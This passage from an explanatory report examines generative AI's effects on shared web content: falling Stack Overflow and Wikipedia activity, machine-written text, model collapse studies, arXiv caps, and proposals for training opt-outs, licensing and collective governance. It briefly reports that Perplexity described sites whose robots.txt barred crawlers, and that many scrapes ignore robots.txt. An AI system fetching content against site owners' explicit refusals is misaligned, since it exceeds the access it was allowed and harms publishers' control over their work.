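Experienced users also cut back early. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that people with more than 100 earlier posts wrote about 15% fewer than expected, and that the drop was clearest in their answers. This may be because answering brings less recognition when fewer people see it. Posts received about as many votes as before, which suggests that ChatGPT had replaced good posts as well as bad ones. Newcomers cut back least in this study, but *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found a sharp fall in their posts.

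Stack Overflow's managers say critics are confusing a change in how people get knowledge with the loss of that knowledge. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, and developers also reported visiting to check AI answers, according to a company statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The archive still holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, and another question about a common problem in an old language would have added little to it.

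The archive of public threads doesn't cover new software. A public thread also shows later users the date of a solution and perhaps a comment that it stopped working in version 3, which they can't see if the exchange happened in a private chat. Models can learn about new tools from manuals and code, but KIberblick calls it an open question whether that makes up for the missing threads.

The same shift may be happening on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. *Coding Alone?* found that how much developers produce had become less closely linked to how much they take part in public discussion and review.

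### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia is losing readers, though far more slowly than Stack Overflow is losing questions. According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024, and blamed chatbots and AI search summaries. A University of Washington paper estimated that Google's AI Overviews reduced Wikipedia's visits from search by about 5%. Google disputes the measure, as Southern (2026) reported in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

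The Wikimedia Foundation has warned that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. So far there is only limited evidence that editors are leaving. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared articles that resemble ChatGPT's answers with articles that don't. Among recently created articles, the similar ones lost more views and more edits, but the result for edits was much less certain. Among older articles, only the effect on views was statistically significant. This suggests that readers can leave without editors leaving too, at least at first.

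### How much new text do machines write?

Contributors who stay may also use chatbots to write. Stack Overflow banned machine-written posts within a week of ChatGPT's release. Even so, *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) found that users it classes as consumers of answers, rather than established producers, began posting answers slightly more like ChatGPT's. Askers accepted a smaller share of these users' answers, perhaps because the answers contained errors or because askers had come to prefer established contributors.

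Web pollution works like overgrazing in Hardin's pasture, because someone who posts a thousand bad machine-written pages keeps the advertising money and bears only a tiny part of the harm to readers and developers. Accurate, useful pages don't cause this harm, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

Two 2025 estimates of the machine-written share differ widely because they measure different things. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the search-marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl. The detector classed about half of the newest articles as mostly machine-written, and that share had stopped rising by May 2025. For *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (2025), Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, checked 900,000 new pages. It found some AI text on 74% of them but classed only 2.5% as entirely machine-written.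 Many people evidently write with AI's help, and there is no clear line between their pages and machine-written ones.

Graphite's detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of articles the firm generated with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. If it flags half of all articles, correcting for both errors lowers the estimate only to about 48%. Testing on one model's raw output is a more serious limitation, because it doesn't measure how well the detector handles other models or text that a person has edited. Common Crawl's copies also lack many of the reputable news sites that block it, so the human-written share of the whole web may be higher.

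Communities with active members and moderators may have less machine-written text. Ibrahim and Zaki estimated that by 2024–25 the share of machine-written posts had risen by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in Reddit's advice communities than in its hobby communities. This figure compares the two groups and doesn't measure the total share. They also found that one of their two detectors could not reliably tell machine-written comments from human ones.

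### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in successive generations of models trained on the output of earlier ones. Rare things disappear first. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, gives the example of a town where 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue. A random sample of 20 people has an 82% chance of containing no red hat. A model trained on such a sample will describe a town where everyone wears blue hats, and if its descriptions enter the next dataset, red hats become even rarer in the data.

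A bell curve shows the same process in numbers:

1. Draw 100 numbers at random from a bell curve whose variance, a measure of its spread, is 1.
2. Fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those 100 numbers most probable. Its center is their average, and its variance is their average squared distance from that center.
3. Throw the numbers away, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve, and fit again.

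The fitted curve is on average slightly too narrow, because the sample's average lies closer to the 100 numbers than the true center does. With *n* numbers, each round multiplies the expected variance by (1 − 1/*n*), so here it shrinks by 1% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. A typical run ends lower, at around 13%, because a few runs that stay wide pull up the average.

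In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated the problem in language models. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round, the models deteriorated only slightly.

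In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that people keep the old data when they add new data. They studied what happens when each generation of models trains on all the data so far, including the original text. For linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data, they proved that error grows without limit if new data replaces the old, but never exceeds about 1.6 times the error of the first fit if new data is added to the old. Their experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

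The bell curve shows why keeping the old data helps. If we keep all the earlier numbers and add 100 new ones each round, the first fit still loses 1% of the variance. In the second round, the pool is twice as large and only half of it is new, so the expected loss is a quarter of 1%. In the third round it is a ninth of 1%. However long the process runs, the expected losses total no more than about 1.6%, so the curve should keep more than 98% of its original variance.

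The web is much closer to this second case. Old pages and old crawls still exist, and people still write new text, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues assumed that all new text came from a model. Developers also filter what they collect. The danger is greater for new subjects, such as a programming tool released in 2026, because there is no older human text about them. If people also stop discussing such tools in public, under-contribution and pollution make each other worse.

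Synthetic data can do harm even when the error it causes is bounded. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strong Model Collapse* that, in a simplified mathematical setting, even 1% synthetic data can keep a model's error above some minimum, so that adding more data of the same mix stops helping. This limits how much a model can improve, which is a much milder problem than its output degenerating into nonsense.

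Developers also make synthetic data on purpose, and its effect depends on how they make it and whether they mix it with human text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text, produced by another model, and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy at predicting text five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on rephrased text wasn't faster, and training on textbooks that a model wrote from scratch gave worse results in many subjects.

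### Who holds the clean text?

Even if models don't collapse, text known to be written by people may become valuable. Burden and colleagues compare it to steel made before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, which makers of sensitive instruments need because later steel carries traces of radiation. Detectors can't reliably filter machine-written text out of newer data, and anyone can change the date on a web page. Burden and colleagues therefore expect companies that collected text before 2022 to have an advantage over newcomers, especially those with private collections from email, messaging or grammar-checking services.

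The argument is weak for the public web. Common Crawl's old snapshots are free to download, and the crawl date shows that the text existed by then, whatever date the page gives. The argument is stronger for private collections, which a newcomer can't copy, and for what people have written since 2022. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that any developer could read a question posted on Stack Overflow, while the same question put to a chatbot belongs to the company that runs it. That company also learns which answers its users liked. A popular chatbot can therefore reduce the supply of public text while giving its owner a private substitute.

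### Moderators' time at arXiv

At arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, the problem is too many contributions. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators saw more "thin papers of narrow scope". On October 1 the site limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) describes the limit as a stopgap response to AI.

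Many people can read the same paper at once, but time moderators spend checking one submission is unavailable for others. An author gains from each extra submission, while everyone in the queue shares the delay. The cap limits each author's submissions, much as a grazing rule might limit each herder's cattle, but it does not limit the number of authors. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152.

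## Who should decide how shared web content is used for AI?

Site owners and AI companies currently share this decision. Owners can refuse AI training, and companies choose whether to respect the refusal. Critics would instead give the decision to a market, to anyone who can read the page, or to a body that acts for everyone who contributes. Each proposal has a serious argument behind it, but outsiders can rarely check what a company does with a page after copying it, which is a problem for all three.

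### Site owners and the shared opt-out

The case for letting owners decide is mostly practical. An owner pays for the site, knows what it is for, and can act without waiting for a court or a legislature. But refusing has been tedious because owners have had to list each company's crawlers separately. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by the IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, counts at least ten ways to refuse. Publishers have adopted them unevenly, and they sometimes contradict one another.

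On October 30, 2026, Kevin Kelley, who works on technical standards at Anthropic, proposed a single robots.txt entry for all participating companies. Under his draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, the owner writes an ordinary entry but names a purpose where the name of a crawler would normally go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

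```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The second line refuses AI training for the whole site, and the third makes an exception for the press kit.

An owner has to write this entry explicitly. A general rule addressed to all crawlers doesn't count, and a file without the entry expresses no preference, according to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. The entry covers only what a company does with a page after fetching it. Crawlers may still visit, so the opt-out won't relieve an overloaded server.

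Four companies backed the draft the same day. OpenAI published its plans in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, and Kelley described Anthropic's on a mailing list. Schwartz (2026) quoted Google's announcement at length in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* and gave Microsoft's timetable in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*.

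| Company | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Has started building support | None given |
| OpenAI | Will honor the entry and keep its existing crawler controls | "In the coming months" |
| Google | Will treat the entry as a block on Google-Extended, unless the site has a separate rule for that name | 2027 |
| Microsoft | Will honor the entry, and will offer a separate setting for live answers | February 1, 2027 |

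The same entry will have different effects at Google and Microsoft. Google-Extended covers both training and grounding (looking up web pages while a model answers a question). A newspaper that uses the shared opt-out will therefore also disappear from the sources of Gemini's answers. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse training but keep grounding. Microsoft lets owners decide the two separately.

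Kelley's draft isn't an official standard. Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center, points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which receives more than 1,000 a year. The Task Force's own working group has spent almost two years on a different approach. Its *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) would add a new kind of line, called Content-Usage, to robots.txt. Kelley's version keeps the existing grammar, which means many crawlers already in use could read it sooner. Cooper thinks the official status of Kelley's draft may not matter if the largest search and AI companies all adopt it.

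Her larger criticism is that the draft leaves out search and live retrieval. The working group had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search, and Google and Microsoft together run almost the entire search market. They could have given owners a simple way to accept search and refuse training. Many owners seem to want that. Among sites that use Cloudflare, 17% refuse AI training but fewer than 1% refuse search (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). Google does have a separate control for its AI search features, which it began testing around the time Britain's competition regulator imposed a binding requirement (PPC Land, *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*).

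Publishers also complain that silence counts as permission. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that writes technical standards, raises this objection in Abu-Fadel's *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (2026). A missing entry formally means no preference, but a company that trains on every page without a refusal treats it as permission. For example, some sites keep pages out of Microsoft's AI products with two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache. Microsoft will stop honoring those tags on March 1, 2027, and will by default allow grounding on pages whose owners haven't set a new preference.

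European Union copyright law had this default before Kelley. It lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rights holder has objected, and objections for online content must be machine-readable. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to obey these objections. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European developers have signed. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and it hasn't committed to the shared training opt-out either.

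Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that works with independent publishers, called the opt-out "window dressing". He observed that the four companies haven't promised to stop using Common Crawl or buying text from other firms that scrape the web. This is a serious gap, because a company could honor every opt-out when it crawls the web itself and then buy the same pages from someone else.

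Even a perfectly enforced opt-out would often leave the choice to the wrong person, the site's owner. Some Reddit users may disagree with the company's decision to allow or refuse AI training on their posts. Owners also don't have to consider the researchers who lose access when a site blocks crawlers.

### Selling access

The best argument for a market is that people would have a reason to keep producing content if AI companies paid for it. A market also lets owners choose terms between giving their work away and withholding it.

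In 2025 Cloudflare introduced pay-per-crawl, which lets a site set a price for each request from an AI crawler. When a crawler requests a page, the server returns the price and delivers the page only if the crawler's operator agrees to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site. Publishers can also sell through shared marketplaces, such as the one described in Microsoft Advertising's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026), or license their work jointly through a group. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer of one such group, the Internet Licensing Collective, as Guaglione (2026) reported in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*.

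The collective pays publishers for content used in AI search. This use is easier to price than training because a search system can record which pages it used for an answer. A trained model has no comparable record, so it is hard to decide which of billions of pages to pay for.

Most contributors would earn very little even if AI developers paid for their content. Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, argues in *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025) that even his site's 80,000 articles are probably not worth much to a developer that trains on billions of documents. Reddit's deal with Google, reported at $60 million a year, supports his argument. It comes to about a fifth of a cent a year for each of the site's 27 billion posts and comments. Someone who had written a thousand of them would get roughly $2.20 a year, even if Reddit passed on all the money.

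Cheap substitutes also hold down the price of licenses. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*, reports Springer's claim that companies can use free credits from scraping services to get a publisher's content much faster than they could negotiate a license. A publisher that can't block these services is selling content that buyers can get elsewhere for almost nothing.

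A working market for training data would favor rich developers, who could buy what they needed while others could not. Lisa Macpherson of the open-internet advocacy group Public Knowledge and Anna Tumadóttir of Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the best-known free licenses, fear that big AI companies and big rights holders will make a deal that shuts out everyone else. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (2026), they note that some AI companies already sign exclusive contracts, which keep data from competitors and the public. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) cites X, which began charging for bulk access to its posts after Elon Musk bought it, which hurt researchers.

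A seller could charge companies and exempt researchers. But it would have to tell them apart, and a crawler can give a false name.

### Leaving the web open

Masnick would leave public pages open to anyone, including people who read them with the help of AI. He accepts that some sites will reasonably block crawlers that collect training data, but he worries that the blocking extends to other AI software. He gives an AI editing tool the sources for each article to check his facts, and a site that blocks all AI software would block that tool too. He expects this broader blocking to strengthen the largest technology companies and make the web less useful for everyone else.

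People who publish under free licenses often regret it when a company they dislike profits from their work. In her 2025 essay *"Wait, not like that"*, Molly White, a writer and longtime Wikipedia editor, warns that restricting access in response shuts out the readers they wanted to reach. She is more worried that AI companies will drain the projects they depend on, and she wants those companies to help fund the projects.

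The evidence on closures supports the view that restrictions on access to web content hurt the public, especially researchers, more than they hurt AI companies. It is weaker support for leaving everything open, because owners who lift restrictions still have to pay for their servers and writers.

Critics of open access reply that taking shared content without giving anything back is exploitation. Ulises Mejias, a communication scholar who compares the large-scale collection of data to colonialism, has called this a "tyranny" of the commons. Everyone has the same terms of access, but only a few companies have the computers to turn the whole web into a product. Creative Commons, which spent two decades encouraging people to share, now says something similar. *How to Keep the Internet Human*, a talk it published in February 2026, argues that a real commons has rules about reuse and that the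 web has become a "free-for-all". Its examples include the use of freely licensed photographs to build facial surveillance technology. The licenses can't prevent this kind of use where copyright law allows it, because Creative Commons deliberately wrote them not to restrict anything that copyright permits.

The critics also object to secrecy. AI companies want access to everyone's data, yet Macpherson and Tumadóttir say these companies consistently lobby against laws that would make them disclose their own, claiming it is a trade secret. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't justify closing websites, because a law requiring companies to publish their sources would address it and leave every page open.

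The educational technologist Stephen Downes (2026) rejects the idea that people should get something in return for the content they share. Responding to Macpherson and Tumadóttir, he denies that the web ever had a bargain for AI to break. He writes that most people online are "just talking to each other" and that new terms would favor institutions over people who only want to share. He is probably right about most people's motives, but a volunteer who wants nothing in return may still object to a company that slows down the site, and the host still has to pay for the traffic.

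The Wikimedia Foundation avoids part of this conflict by charging heavy users for fast, reliable delivery while keeping the articles free. This works because Wikimedia doesn't need to sell the text. A newspaper can't copy the arrangement as easily because the text is its main product.

### Collective governance

Owners, buyers and readers each decide for themselves, so none of them has to consider the web as a whole. Supporters of collective governance want somebody to do so. Huang and Siddarth proposed several measures in 2023:

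- Developers would disclose their training data in a standard format.
- Groups of companies would jointly fund organizations that monitor and audit models.
- Developers would contribute high-quality data back to the commons.
- People who supply data for refining a model would own a share in it.

Disclosure is the easiest requirement to start with, and the AI Act already requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. Joint funding again raises the free-rider problem, because each company would prefer that its competitors pay. Requiring developers to contribute data could do harm as well as good, since they might meet the requirement with machine-written text.

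In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), Alan Chan, Herbie Bradley and Nitarshan Rajkumar proposed a public data trust that would collect web content and license it to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. The public would gain income and some control over how companies use the data. To keep developers from bypassing the trust, they suggested combining technical checks, regulation and rewards for using its data.

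Because the trust would put the money in a common fund, nobody would need to work out how much each page had earned, a problem that pay-per-crawl can't solve. But the fund's managers would have to choose among recipients such as Wikipedia, local newspapers and people who lost work to AI, and contributors in many countries would disagree about the choice. Any law that forced companies to use the trust would be national or regional, although the web is global. Companies could also keep using their old copies of the web unless a regulator could detect it.

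Creative Commons and Public Knowledge are looking for shared principles instead of a new institution. Macpherson and Tumadóttir want policymakers to encourage, or if necessary require, AI developers and rights holders to keep the commons open for beneficial uses. The Creative Commons talk names four areas where limits on reuse could help:

- credit for sources
- a duty to keep knowledge available for others to reuse
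- money to sustain production
- bans on harmful uses

It also proposes judging any new limit by whether it concentrates power further or spreads it out. In September the organization added that no experiment should come at the expense of public-interest uses. Downes quoted that statement in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026) and criticized it for making sharing a transaction. These principles would rule out some bad arrangements, such as an exclusive contract for a public archive, but they give much less guidance on who would enforce the good ones.

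### Applying Ostrom's principles

Ostrom identified eight features of commons that had lasted for generations. Four of them bear most directly on web data:

- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- a say in the rules for the people they affect
- monitoring by users or by people who answer to them
- penalties that start small and increase with repeated violations

For something as large as the web, they point to likely weaknesses but don't prove that an arrangement will fail.

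| | Boundaries | A say for those affected | Monitoring | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner opt-outs | Clear for each site | Owners only | Possible for crawling, hard for training | Blocking, lawsuits, some regulation |
| Market | Set by contract | Buyers and sellers | Easier for live retrieval than for training | Contract claims |
| Open access | None | No rules to vote on | None | None |
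| Public data trust | Unclear for a global web | Contributors, if the trust represents them | Needs access to company records | Loss of license, regulation |

Open access does worst on this test, but the test is a poor fit for open access because reading an article doesn't use it up. The principles matter more for resources that can run out, such as server capacity and volunteers' willingness to keep working.

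Owner opt-outs and markets have clear boundaries but give most contributors no say. A trust or another collective body could give contributors a say, though its boundaries would be hard to draw. Wikipedia comes closest to combining clear boundaries with a say for contributors, because its volunteers write the text and make many of their own rules. Even so, they don't control what AI companies do with copies of it.

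Every arrangement is hard to monitor. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for controlling and charging AI bots, found that 30% of web scrapes violated explicit robots.txt instructions, according to Macpherson and Tumadóttir. TollBit's customers may have worse bot problems than most sites, but if the figure is even roughly right for the wider web, voluntary compliance is poor.

Another widely repeated number shows much less. ScalePost, which tracks AI traffic for publishers, counted about a billion requests in 30 days from crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt files. This low share doesn't necessarily mean the crawlers neglect the file, because a crawler can read it once and then fetch thousands of pages, and the official standard allows it to keep a copy for a day. The 0.15% comes to 1.5 million requests across just over 50 publisher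 properties, or nearly 1,000 a day per property. If each of the four companies checked once a day, each property would get only four. The average could still hide a crawler that never checks, and a crawler that reads the file may not obey it.

In a more direct test in 2025, Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had listed, barred all crawlers in their robots.txt files, and asked the AI search service Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity described their contents in detail. Masnick objects that a program fetching a page because a user asked about it acts more like a browser than a training crawler. Cloudflare's result is good evidence that Perplexity retrieved pages whose owner had refused crawlers, but it doesn't show whether anyone used them for training.

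The shared training opt-out will make violations harder to detect. If a crawler ignores an ordinary robots.txt ban, the site's owner can find the visit in the server's logs. The new entry permits the visit and prohibits only a later use, which happens inside the company. The owner would need a disclosure law, an outside auditor or a whistleblower to learn whether the company had kept its promise.

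Hosts can already impose graduated penalties for excessive crawling by slowing a bot before they block it, but they have no comparable penalty for training. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elsewhere, an owner who suspects that a company ignored an opt-out usually has to sue, and may need the company's own records to prove it.
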